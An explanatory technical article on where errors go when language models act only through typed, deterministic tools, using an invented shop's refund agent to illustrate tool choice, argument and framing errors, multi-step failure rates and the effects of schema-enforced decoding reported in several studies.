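# Where errors go when language models may only act through deterministic tools

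## Acting only through typed tools

In tool calling, or function calling, a language model writes a structured request, and conventional code reads the request and carries it out. Some developers build systems in which the model can affect things only through such requests, so code issues the refund or computes the score. The appeal is that code does the same thing every time, while a language model may not. But the model still picks the tool, fills in the values and decides what problem to give it. The question is whether this design eliminates the model's mistakes or moves them into those choices.

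### What the model does and what the code does

A language model is a program that produces text in tokens, each a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes the first stage of training as predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, with no labels marking statements as true or false. The model learns to write fluently and picks up many facts, but nothing at this stage distinguishes true sentences from plausible ones. Later stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "post-training", adjust the model with worked examples and rewards. Even then, the same request can produce different answers.

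On its own, a language model can only write text, so it cannot look up an order or move money. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for supervising tool-using models, traces the practice of giving models tools to two early projects, MRKL and Toolformer. MRKL is a design in which the model passes parts of a problem to specialized modules, and Toolformer is a model that learned when to call a calculator, a search engine or a calendar.

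An invented online shop shows how the arrangement works. Its support agent is a language model with three tools:

- `look_up_order(order_id)` returns the contents, price and delivery dates of an order.
- `issue_refund(order_id, amount, reason)` pays money back to the customer.
- `hand_to_human()` passes the conversation to a member of staff.

The shop refunds the shipping fee when a parcel arrives late and the full price when the goods arrive damaged. A customer writes that order 4471, a coffee grinder, arrived nine days late in a battered box, and asks for a refund. The grinder cost $80, plus $12 for shipping. It works perfectly, so the customer is due $12.

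The exchange between model and code then runs in a loop.

1. The developer writes a definition of each tool, and software places the definitions in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it responds. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, reproduces the template for this text. The model gets no sight of the code behind the tool, so a tool is, from its side, a few lines of description.
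2. The model generates a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) writes this as a pair, *c* = ⟨*n*, *args*⟩, where *n* is the tool's name and *args* must fit that tool's parameter specification. Here the call is `look_up_order("4471")`.
3. Code checks the call and runs it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, obliges the program that offers the tools to validate every input.
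4. The result goes back into the conversation as more text. The model reads it and either makes another call, in this case `issue_refund("4471", 12.00, "late_delivery")`, or stops.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool reports an out-of-range value or a broken business rule in an error message that the model can read, so the model can correct the call and try again. It may use that message well or badly.

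### Schemas, types and determinism

The definition in the first step contains a schema, the machine-readable description of a tool's name, parameters, types and allowed values. For the refund tool it might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pays money back to the customer for one order.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
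      "amount":   {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
      "reason":   {"type": "string",
                   "enum": ["late_delivery", "damaged", "wrong_item"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"]
  }
}
```

A parameter's type is the kind of value it accepts, such as a number, a string of characters or a true/false flag. The `enum` line limits a string to a fixed list of values. A call has a structural error if it breaks the schema, for example by giving the amount as "twelve dollars" or by inventing a `currency` parameter that the tool rejects. It has a semantic error if it satisfies the schema but does the wrong thing. Developers can prevent most structural errors through schema enforcement, which stops the model from generating any token that would break the schema.

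A deterministic tool returns the same result whenever it gets the same input and state. Microsoft's *Deterministic and nondeterministic functions*, part of the manual for its SQL Server database, contrasts a function that averages a column, which always returns the same figure for the same data, with one that returns the current time, which does not. If the shop's agent sends an identical refund call twice, the code may pay the first and refuse the second because nothing remains to refund. The tool is still deterministic, because the order's balance changed between the calls. Determinism makes a tool's results repeatable but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

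### Tool-only systems and chatbots that have tools

Most assistants with tools can respond without using them. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes this default, in which the model determines on each turn whether to call a tool or respond directly. Even when the model calls a tool, it usually writes the final answer. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri et al., 2025) describes a workflow in which the tool's response returns to the model, which then writes an answer for the user in ordinary language. That answer can be wrong even when the lookup was correct.

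In a tool-only system, only the model's tool calls count as outcomes. The support agent may write to the customer, for instance to ask for an order number, but a message promising $80 moves no money. The customer may reasonably feel that the promise counts, but the definition deliberately leaves out that kind of harm and covers only what happens to the order and the shop's accounts.

The software around the model usually enforces the restriction. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a setting that requires at least one call in a response. Anthropic's guide lists several of its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, that reject forced calls, so developers who want tool-only behavior from them have to write code that ignores everything except calls. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems build agents, includes the log of one such decision. The builder began to enforce tool-only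 output for actions after a response from the retail agent it was building mixed explanatory text with a tool call.

Systems range from fully to partly tool-only. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes customer-service software from the company Rasa in which the model translates the conversation into a small command language and deterministic business logic does the rest. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a tool layer for designing changes to genomes, applies the restriction to numbers. An audit compares every figure in the model's plan with the tool results. A prose reply with no figures passes the audit even if the model has called no tool, and the audit does not check whether the reply is useful.

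### Why designers want the restriction

One reason is that calls are easier to audit than prose. A log of calls shows which function ran and with which values, whereas an auditor has to interpret a chat transcript. Anthropic advises that if a developer is writing code to extract a decision from the model's prose, "that decision should have been a tool call." The Model Context Protocol recommends logging tool use for auditing.

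Designers can also pass exact arithmetic to code, so they don't need to know how well a given model adds. *OpaqueToolsBench* describes language models as often unreliable at operations as simple as adding numbers, though stronger models do better.

The most ambitious reason to restrict a model to typed tools is to move rules out of the prompt, where the model may not follow them, and into code that blocks any call that breaks them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) does this for simulated customer service, with rules on eligibility, missing consent and refund arguments. How much of a policy can be moved into code depends on the policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) converts only what it calls the "tool-enforceable subset" of the written policies for three customer-service domains, which is 45 rules covering 43 tools. The model still has to apply the rest from the written policy,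 such as judgments about what a customer means.

None of this requires the model to behave predictably. For regulated software development, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes that different runs may produce different results, as long as a final check controls which result becomes the official one. The shop could likewise let its agent's wording vary from day to day, provided that the ledger changes only through `issue_refund`.

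### How a valid call goes wrong

All the calls in the table below satisfy the schema. Only the second-to-last is the call the shop would have wanted, and it still fails.

| Where the fault lies | What happens with order 4471 |
|---|---|
| Tool choice | The model calls `hand_to_human()`, although the rule on late deliveries settles the case. |
| Argument selection | The model calls `issue_refund("4471", 80.00, "late_delivery")`. |
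| Input framing | The model calls `issue_refund("4471", 80.00, "damaged")`. |
| The tool itself | The model calls `issue_refund("4471", 12.00, "late_delivery")`; the code takes the amount for cents and pays 12 cents. |
| Reading a result | `look_up_order` returns a refundable balance of $80, the most that the shop could still pay out; the model takes it for the sum due and refunds $80 for lateness. |

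Tool choice covers which tool the model calls and in what order, and whether it calls one at all, asks a question or stops. Argument selection covers the values for the chosen tool's parameters. Input framing is wider and covers which facts, assumptions and question the model gives the tool.

Errors in argument selection and input framing can be hard to tell apart, because the framing also reaches the tool as an argument, the word "damaged". A workable test is whether the call would be right if the model's reading of the situation were correct. Refunding eighty dollars for a late parcel breaks the shop's rules however one reads the customer's message, so the error is in argument selection. Eighty dollars is the right refund for a broken grinder, but no grinder is broken, so the error is in the framing.

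In its guide, OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments they already know, and gives the example of a refund function that takes no order number because code supplies it. The shop could also drop `amount` from the schema and have code derive the sum from the reason. That would rule out the mistaken $80 for lateness, but the model could still wrongly choose "damaged", since the code has no information about the grinder's condition. Similarly, in one task in *Breaking the Chain* (2026), the model fills in a grading checklist and then calls a tool that computes the score from the ticks. The tool calculates the score exactly, but the model still decides which boxes to tick.

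The last two rows fall outside the three choices the question began with. A bug in a deterministic tool repeats the same error, underpaying every late customer by the same factor until someone notices. Even without a bug, rules in code can differ from the written policy. Two of the *LEANGUARD* rules, for example, are stricter than the policy. A misread result produces the same call as the error in the argument selection row, so an investigator needs to see what the model read as well as what it sent to tell which of the two occurred.

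### What the model asks and how others ask the model

Input framing concerns what the model submits to the tool, whereas a presentation effect is a change in the model's calls caused by the wording of the request, the tool descriptions or the schema while the task stays the same. Suppose the shop renames the value "damaged" to "item_or_packaging_damaged" but leaves its refund rules alone. The battered box now seems to fit, so the model may start to classify late parcels as damaged goods. The renaming has caused a presentation effect, and the misdescribed case is an error of input framing. Either can occur without the other. A new wording might change only the amount, and a model might misjudge the grinder under any wording.

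Anthropic calls detailed tool descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance." Its guide compares two definitions of the same stock-price tool, which could both run identical code. One fully explains when to use the tool, and the other describes it in a single short sentence.

The literature often fails to separate problems in the text a model reads from problems in the arguments it passes to a tool, partly because both are called "input". *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) uses the word for the text the model reads. Bandlamudi and colleagues use "input specification errors" for mistakes in the arguments, such as passing the string "Image" where the tool expects a list. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, draws a related distinction between two earlier classifications. One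 covers errors in the agent's output, and the other covers what the user's instruction left unspecified. If a user omits an order number and the model makes one up, the made-up number is the model's error, even though the gap in the instruction led to it.

### The evidence to come

Some answers follow from the design alone, since it determines which errors a type check and a deterministic function could catch. This reasoning must also separate errors that the design removes from those that it moves elsewhere and those that another fault had hidden. Controlled experiments go further by changing one element at a time: whether software enforces the schema, whether the model or a tool does the calculation, or the wording of an otherwise unchanged task.

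Other researchers have read through failures one by one. Some of them study formalization, the translation of a problem from ordinary language into code or logic that a solver can run. Because the solver makes no errors, translation errors are easier to see. Agent benchmarks are more similar to the shop. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes one of the most common, τ²-bench, which gives an agent a written policy, some tools that only read records and others that change them. In some of its tasks, the right response is to refuse. There are also reports from systems in use, where the customers are real and nobody has written down the correct call in advance.

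## What types and determinism can and cannot rule out

If the shop's tools are deterministic and their code has no bugs, the wrong sum can leave the account only if the model sent a wrong call. The model may have misread the customer's message or the output of `look_up_order`, but either mistake can affect the money only through a call. If the code has bugs, a faulty tool is the only other explanation.

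*ToolGate* (2026) states this division formally. It gives every tool a contract, written {P} t {Q} in the notation of Hoare logic, a method for proving things about programs. P is a condition on the recorded state that must hold before tool t runs, and Q is a condition that the result must meet. For the refund tool, P might require that the order exists and its balance covers the refund, and Q might require that the balance falls by exactly that amount. Code that meets this contract pays the requested amount on the requested order. The contract cannot show whether the shop owed the customer that amount unless the recorded state contains the answer.

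*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) formalizes what a model gains from a tool. A model that works only in text must generate a computation's result token by token, and its chance of guessing that result shrinks exponentially as the result becomes harder to predict. A model with a tool gets the result from a single call. The argument extends to tools that check candidate answers, which cut off a wrong line of reasoning as soon as it fails the check. But a calculator still returns an exact product when the model gives it the wrong numbers, and a checker passes any wrong answer that meets its test.

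### Multiplying the chances

The chance that a single call is right is a product of three factors, where the bar means "given that":

P(right call) = P(right tool) × P(right arguments | right tool) × P(right framing | right tool and arguments)

With invented values of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, the product is about 0.90. Out of 1,000 calls, 20 go to the wrong tool, 49 of the rest have a wrong argument, and 28 of the remainder are for the wrong problem, which leaves 903 correct calls. The formula has no factor for the tool's own arithmetic because that factor is 1 when the code is correct. If the model did the arithmetic itself and got it right nine times in ten, the product would drop to 0.81.

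Multiplying this way is exact even when the mistakes depend on one another, because each factor counts only the cases in which the earlier parts went right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) makes the same point about chains of steps. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang et al., 2026) reports a two-factor version, in which GPT-4 translates logic questions from the US law school admission test into programs for a solver. The system produced a usable program for 91.7% of the questions, and 85.5% of those led to the right answer, which multiplies to the 78.4% overall accuracy it reports.

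Tasks that need more calls are more likely to fail. If each call is right with probability 0.98 and a task needs all of them to be right, it succeeds with probability 0.98ⁿ for n calls, or about 0.82 for 10 calls and 0.55 for 30. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that, in general, N steps with an error rate of ε per step succeed with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). At a 2% error rate, a task of 50 calls therefore succeeds at most 37% of the time.

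These figures assume that the calls succeed or fail independently. Lin and colleagues use a coin flip to show how wrong that assumption can be. Suppose an agent takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. Multiplying gives a 1/4 chance that both succeed. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the true chance is 1/2, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is 0.

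By the same reasoning, a success rate of 0.98 per call allows anywhere from 40% to 98% of 30-call tasks to succeed. The rate is 40% if no task contains more than one wrong call, because the errors then spread over 30 × 2% = 60% of tasks. It is 98% if all the errors fall in the same 2% of tasks. For a given error rate per call, more tasks therefore succeed when errors cluster.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes the opposite, that positively correlated errors make long tasks exponentially more likely to fail. That cannot be right if the error rate per call stays fixed, and the paper's formula for the failure probability exceeds 1 for long enough tasks. The paper also reports that reliability fell faster than linearly with task length. An error rate that rises during the task would explain this better, for instance because the model builds on its earlier mistakes.

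The figure of 0.55 also depends on the assumption that a wrong call is final. If the model types order 4471 as 44771, the tool reports that no such order exists, and the model can try again. Suppose half of the wrong calls produce an error message and the model always corrects them. The effective success rate per call rises to 0.99, and all 30 calls succeed 74% of the time. The other half, such as $80 for a late parcel, go through without an error message, so nothing prompts the model to check them.

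*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails irreversibly with probability 0.05. If contaminated runs never recover, only about 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. If they recover with probability 0.25 at each step, about 60% do. The probabilities are illustrative, but they show how much a run's chance of avoiding failure depends on whether anything in the system detects the error.

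There is some evidence that models recover from visible errors. *Draw2Think* (2026), in which a model solves geometry problems by giving commands to a drawing engine, reports that about 95% of calls succeed at the tool layer and that many problems with a failed call still end in the right answer. *PruneTIR* (2026) found that when models fixed a failed call, they usually did so within a few turns, but that runs ending in a wrong answer had more failed calls. The failed calls may have caused the wrong answers, or hard problems may have caused both.

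### Removed, moved and uncovered errors

Giving a step to a tool can remove errors. It can also move them, by creating new ones elsewhere, or uncover errors that another fault had hidden. Comparing the number of failures before and after the change can easily hide which of these happened.

Imagine 100 tasks in which a model takes values from a text and calculates with them. It makes an arithmetic error in 18 tasks and takes a wrong value from the text in 12. Four tasks have both errors, so 26 fail. A reviewer assigns each failure to one category and counts the four with both errors as arithmetic. The developer then gives the model a calculator.

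| | Model does the arithmetic | Calculator does the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an arithmetic fault | 18 | 0 |
| Tasks with a wrong value | 12 | 12 |
| Tasks with both faults | 4 | 0 |
| Tasks with a wrong tool | 0 | 3 |
| **Tasks that fail** | **26** | **15** |
| Failures filed under "wrong value" | 8 | 12 |
| Share of failures filed under "wrong value" | 31% | 80% |

The calculator removes the only fault in 14 tasks. The four tasks with both faults still fail, but the reviewer now counts them as wrong-value failures. The calculator also introduces three errors of a new kind, in which the model calls the wrong tool. The model picks a wrong value in 12 of the 100 tasks, exactly as before. But the reviewer's count of wrong-value failures rises from 8 to 12, and from 31% to 80% of all failures, which makes the model look much worse at picking values.

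A fault's share of failures depends on how common the other faults are, so shares mislead even when no fault hides another. Suppose 18 tasks had only arithmetic faults and 8 had only wrong values. If the calculator fixed the arithmetic and caused no new errors, the share of wrong values would rise from 31% to 100%, but the same eight tasks would still fail. To show that errors have moved, a study needs the number of tasks with each fault, out of all tasks attempted, before and after the change.

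It also helps to run the same tasks with and without the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* for models that can zoom into an image. They express the change in accuracy as gains on tasks that the model fails without the tool, minus harms on tasks that it solves without the tool. In the table, accuracy rises by 11 points, from 74% to 85%. If the three wrong-tool errors fall on tasks that the model solved without the calculator, there are 14 gains and 3 harms. If they fall on tasks that it failed because of arithmetic, there are 11 gains and no harms. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but only in the first does adding the calculator make the model fail tasks it could already solve.

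Ma and colleagues also divide gains and harms by whether the model called the tool, since merely having the tool available may make a model fail a task it used to solve. In their experiments, training mostly reduced the harms and did little to help the tool correct the model's own failures. They studied only zooming, so this may not hold for other tools.

### One label for each failure

The reviewer in the example hid four wrong values by filing each failure under a single error. Published error analyses often do the same. The one for MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, counts only the earliest error. *ToolWeaver* (2026) tests agents that choose from nearly 47,000 programming interfaces, and it labels each failure by the first error found when checking the number of steps, then the tool, then the parameters. Between the simplest and the hardest tasks, the share of failures labeled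 as a wrong tool rises from 71% to 95%, while the share labeled as wrong parameters falls to 4.9%. *ToolWeaver* calls that fall artificial, because in the hardest tasks the model rarely gets past the choice of tool.

Looking for the earliest fault makes sense because a later one may be only its consequence. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) first labels what visibly went wrong and then works backward to the source. If a model picks the wrong tool and then fills in arguments for it, the wrong arguments count as a symptom. But a later fault may also have its own cause. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 34 of them, it recorded a second, independent fault whose effects also reached the failure. Repairing only the first fault might not have saved those runs.

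Counting every fault can instead overstate the number of errors. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) used a language model to score 391 records of generated tool calls. Filing each failing record under its lowest score gives 223 cases of wrong values. Counting every score below the maximum raises that to 240 and also raises the totals for the other faults. However, the scoring instructions require a wrong value to lower the scores for type, format and relevance too, so one mistake can be counted several times.

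Reporting the overlap is more informative. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), which tests a model on number puzzles without a calculator, shows calculation errors, planning errors and their overlap as separate groups. *ToolMATH* (2026) allows several labels per failed run and analyzes which ones occur together. Either method would have revealed the four tasks hidden in the table.

### What a schema can check

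*Try, Check and Retry* (2026) lists the usual rules of a schema check: the tool must exist, the argument names must match the definition, no required argument may be missing, and each value must have the declared type. Code can check all these rules, along with any range or fixed list of allowed values, from the call and the schema alone.

Other questions depend on facts outside the call. If the model swaps two digits and requests a refund on order 4417, the schema accepts the number because it allows any string. A developer can catch this mistake by adding code to the tool that compares the order with the customer's account. No such check is possible for the grinder's condition. The model also has to ask whether the customer would prefer a replacement, or infer it from the message.

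*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three strengths of constraint, which the shop could apply to the rule that a refund must not exceed the order price. With a prompt-only constraint, the prompt includes the rule, but nothing checks that the model follows it. With a code-checked constraint, the program tests the amount and rejects or repairs a bad one. With a capability-bound constraint, the model has no way to break the rule, for example because the shop has removed the `amount` parameter. This is the strongest form, but it covers only that rule.

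Stricter checks can also expose semantic errors that structural errors had hidden. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that schema enforcement raised the share of well-formed calls from one small model, Qwen3-8B, by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls by only 5.5 points. The simplest explanation is that about a third of the repaired calls had been wrong only in form, while the rest had also been wrong in substance, so enforcement turned them from structural errors into semantic ones.

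### When the right option is missing

The `reason` parameter of the refund tool accepts only "late_delivery", "damaged" and "wrong_item". Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never came. Without schema enforcement, the model might write "never_arrived" with a probability of 0.70, "late_delivery" with 0.15, "damaged" with 0.10 and "wrong_item" with 0.05. Schema enforcement blocks the first answer and, in simplified terms, scales the others up to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The most likely result is a refund of the shipping fee for a grinder that the customer does not have. The log shows a valid call and does not show that the model's most probable answer was blocked.

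The model could have avoided this by calling `hand_to_human()` instead. But once it has begun to write the reason for a refund, enforcement leaves it no way to stop and reconsider. A setting that forces a refund call would also remove the option to hand off. Required parameters create similar pressure because the model must fill them. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a test in which models given incomplete requests tended to make up plausible values rather than ask for the missing ones. In *ToolMATH*, when the right tool was absent from the list, errors in tool choice occurred alongside a wider range of other errors.

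An explicit way to abstain, such as an "other" value that sends the case to staff, makes the schema fit cases the developer did not foresee. But staff then also handle cases the model might have got right. If a handover costs the shop $5 of staff time and a wrong refund overpays by $68, abstaining is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above about 7%.

Giving a model the option to abstain does not ensure that it uses the option well. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, accuracy at abstaining ranged from 0.460 to 0.915 across models, a wider spread than for the correctness of the calls. Measured accuracy also depends on how abstentions are scored. Ni and colleagues' system abstains when it cannot produce a usable program, and their overall accuracy counts this as a wrong answer.

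### When a wrong value changes nothing

A wrong argument does not always lead to a wrong outcome. Suppose the shop adds a tool, `late_refund(days_late)`, which pays $12 if the parcel was at least one day late and nothing otherwise. The grinder came nine days late, but if the model passes 7, the customer still gets the correct $12. Passing x′ instead of x does not change the result when f(x′) = f(x), and a function that maps many inputs to one output has many such pairs of inputs.

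Near a threshold, a small error can change the same function's result. If a parcel came one day late and the model passes 0 instead of 1, the customer loses the whole refund, although this error is smaller than the one from 9 to 7. With order numbers, any error matters, since a number that is off by one digit belongs to somebody else's order. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its effect, which depends on the function and the true value.

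The 7 counts as an error in a test that compares arguments but not in one that compares final results. In the earlier calculation, 5% of calls to the right tool had a wrong argument. If a fifth of those were harmless, the factor for arguments would rise from 0.95 to 0.96 and the chance of a right outcome from 0.90 to 0.91. Both ways of counting are valid, but studies that use different ones cannot be compared directly.

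A wrong value that is harmless at first can also cause harm later. In 74 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents kept a faulty belief or plan and used it again. If the shop's agent goes on to claim compensation from the courier for each day of delay, the 7, which made no difference to the customer's refund, will cost the shop two days' compensation.

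## Experiments that enforce the schema during generation

Researchers can test whether typed calls fix content as well as form by giving the same model the same tasks with schema enforcement on and off. They keep the schema and the wording of its keys the same, so enforcement alone should account for any difference. They then count how many outputs satisfy the schema and how many are correct.

### How software blocks invalid tokens

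Models usually write their calls in JSON, a text format for structured data. Before the model starts writing, software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are allowed, or into an automaton, a list of states and the characters that may follow in each. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, compares two such programs. XGrammar compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average. Three steps then repeat for every token:

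1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The software finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero, which is called masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and picks the next token from the result.

Suppose a tool's schema declares `price` to be a number, and a receipt shows $4.98. The model has written `{"price":` and is about to continue. With invented probabilities, masking works like this:

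| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed in a number? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` (opens a string) | 0.62 | no | 0 |
| `$` | 0.08 | no | 0 |
| `4` | 0.28 | yes | 0.93 |
| `5` | 0.02 | yes | 0.07 |

Left alone, the model would most likely write the string "4.98", which breaks the schema. With masking it most likely writes the number 4.98.

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call the total probability of the allowed tokens the feasible mass, α, which is 0.30 here. An allowed token's probability changes from π to π/α. They measure the distortion at each token as log(1/α), which is zero when the model would have written a valid token anyway. These distortions add up over the output.

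Because the software masks one token at a time, the result can differ from what the model would have chosen among the valid answers. Suppose a customer of the shop writes that a working grinder came late in a damp box. Without enforcement, the model would give the reason as "damp_packaging" with probability 0.54, "late_delivery" with 0.40 and "damaged" with 0.06. The schema allows only the last two. If the shop's code discarded invalid answers and asked again, it would get "late_delivery" 87% of the time and "damaged" 13%. But "damp_packaging" and "damaged" both begin with the token "dam", which the software must allow because it can still become "damaged". The model writes "dam" with probability 0.60, and the software then blocks every ending except "aged", so the chance of a refund for damage is 60% instead of 13%.

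### What the providers guarantee

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a `strict` setting that enforces the schema in tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the setting guarantees that the tool's name is valid and that the arguments follow the schema. The document's example is a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Without the setting, the model might send "two" or "2" as text, and with it the call contains the number 2. The schema would also accept 3, even if that were the wrong number of passengers.

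OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide acknowledges that "Structured Outputs can still contain mistakes." It also warns that the model always tries to follow the schema, so it may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values in that case.

Even for form, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees compliance only "in most cases". The output may break the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit. The model may also change the capitalization of a listed value, with no sign of an error in the response. A refund tool that compared strings exactly would then reject a call that gave the right reason for the refund.

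Strict modes also support only part of the schema language. The shop's refund schema sets a minimum of 0 for the amount. OpenAI can enforce that minimum, but Anthropic's interface returns an error for it, so the shop would have to remove it and check for negative refunds in its own code. Both companies also require the schema to forbid extra parameters explicitly, and the shop's schema doesn't. According to OpenAI's help page, a developer who turns on strict mode with an unsupported schema gets an error. But if the developer leaves the setting out, one of OpenAI's interfaces tries to convert the schema and, if that fails, runs the tool without enforcement, indicated only by `strict: false` in the response.

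OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (August 2024) reported that a new model with enforcement followed complex schemas 100% of the time in the company's tests, while an older model did so less than 40% of the time. The comparison cannot show how much enforcement contributed, because the models were different and OpenAI had also trained the new one to understand complicated schemas better.

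### Five small models and fourteen tasks

Chavan's experiment runs the same five models with and without enforcement. They have 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. Each model did 14 tasks, of which five asked for JSON objects, three for data matching a given schema, three for function calls and three for details from a business card, a receipt and a log. Each task ran once without enforcement, once with Outlines and once with XGrammar, for 210 outputs in all. The models always chose the most probable token, so the outputs involved no random sampling.

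Chavan scores each output for validity and for content. In extraction tasks, the content score is the share of fields with the expected value, ignoring differences in case and punctuation. In function-calling tasks, half of the score is for calling the right functions and half for including the required parameters.

| Model | Valid, no enforcement | Content, no enforcement | Content, Outlines | Content, XGrammar |
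|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

With either program, all five models produced valid output on every task. Content scores also rose, except for the largest model, whose score had no room to improve. The 1B model with XGrammar scored higher than the 3B model without enforcement, but the 3B model also improved with XGrammar and stayed slightly ahead.

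Most of the gain in content scores came from fixing the format. In the receipt task, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" or "$4.98", and scored 0. Enforcing the schema made them write the prices as numbers, which were correct, and their scores rose to 1.

Another task asked for a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search function, with or without enforcement, and scored 0.2 each time. The schema required at least one call, so one call was valid. Requiring two calls would have forced a second call here, but also for every request that needs only one. In the terms used for the shop, leaving out the email is an error of tool choice.

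Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The function-call score checks that required parameters are present but doesn't check what they contain, so this email counted as correct content. Enforcement can supply a required parameter by itself, so half of this content score partly measures form.

Chavan wrote the 14 tasks by hand, and each is worth 7 points of validity. Without enforcement, the five models produced a total of only eight invalid outputs. The smallest model's result seems to depend on two tasks. A score of 0 on the receipt task, 0.2 on the search-and-email task, and 1 on everything else gives an average of exactly 0.871, and repairing the receipt raises it to exactly 0.943. The study shows that enforcement can leave a content error uncorrected, but 14 tasks are too few to tell how often that happens or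 how it changes with model size.

### Valid answers that are wrong

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) used many more problems and found that enforcement can make answers worse. Three models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, each attempted 1,000 generated problems in five output modes, for 15,000 outputs in total. The problems covered two-step arithmetic, joining the last letters of words, tracking who holds an object, true/false logic and choosing arguments for a calendar tool. The main comparison is between asking for JSON in the prompt and enforcing a schema that holds only the answer.

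| Outcome | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | about 0% |

Enforcing the schema barely changed the share of outputs that were both valid and right. Almost all the invalid outputs became valid but wrong. Most of them would have been wrong anyway, so enforcement exposed errors that bad formatting had hidden. But without enforcement, 7.7% of all outputs had the right answer inside unusable JSON. Fixing the format perfectly would have made 19.7% of outputs both valid and right, while enforcement achieved 11.0%. Ray calls this loss the constraint tax.

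The change in the middle row is the worrying one for a tool-only system, because a valid but wrong call produces no error message that could prompt a correction.

The losses varied by task and model. In arithmetic, the share of right answers fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, perhaps because the schema had room only for the answer and small models need to write out their working. In true/false logic, the share of usable right answers rose from 27.2% to 33.3%, because without enforcement the models often put the right value in a malformed object. One of the three models, SmolLM2, gained from enforcement overall. The models were also weak at these problems. None solved a single calendar problem in either mode, so that fifth of the test could not show an effect on accuracy. In a separate run with a 3B model, the share of right answers still fell, from 39.0% to 23.7%.

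This explains much of the disagreement with Chavan, whose tasks mostly involve copying facts into the required format, with little reasoning. The two studies also score formatting errors differently. Chavan gives no credit for a price written as text, while Ray's answer-accuracy measure counts a correct answer even in broken JSON, which makes models without schema enforcement look better.

In a separate calendar test that resembles a real tool call, Ray had a 1.5B model turn 200 requests into calls with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. All outputs were valid with and without schema enforcement, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, only the duration was wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid call for 180 minutes.

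Masking alone cannot easily explain the 43.5-point loss. If a model's own outputs always satisfy the grammar, masking never removes a token the model would have written, so enforcement should change nothing. All 200 outputs without enforcement passed the validity check, so either the grammar was stricter than the check, for instance by fixing an order of keys that the check ignores, or something else differed between the runs. Ray also reports that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two programs ran the model, and that one of them needed a patch before it worked. The loss may therefore be due more to one software setup than to schemas.

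### Letting the model work first

Reddy and colleagues tested whether the masking or the instructions cause the loss. On 500 competition mathematics problems, they compared a plain prompt, a prompt that describes the schema, and the same prompt with the schema enforced, for six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Describing the schema lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points. The loss persisted in the largest model, whose accuracy fell from 70.8% to 47.6%.

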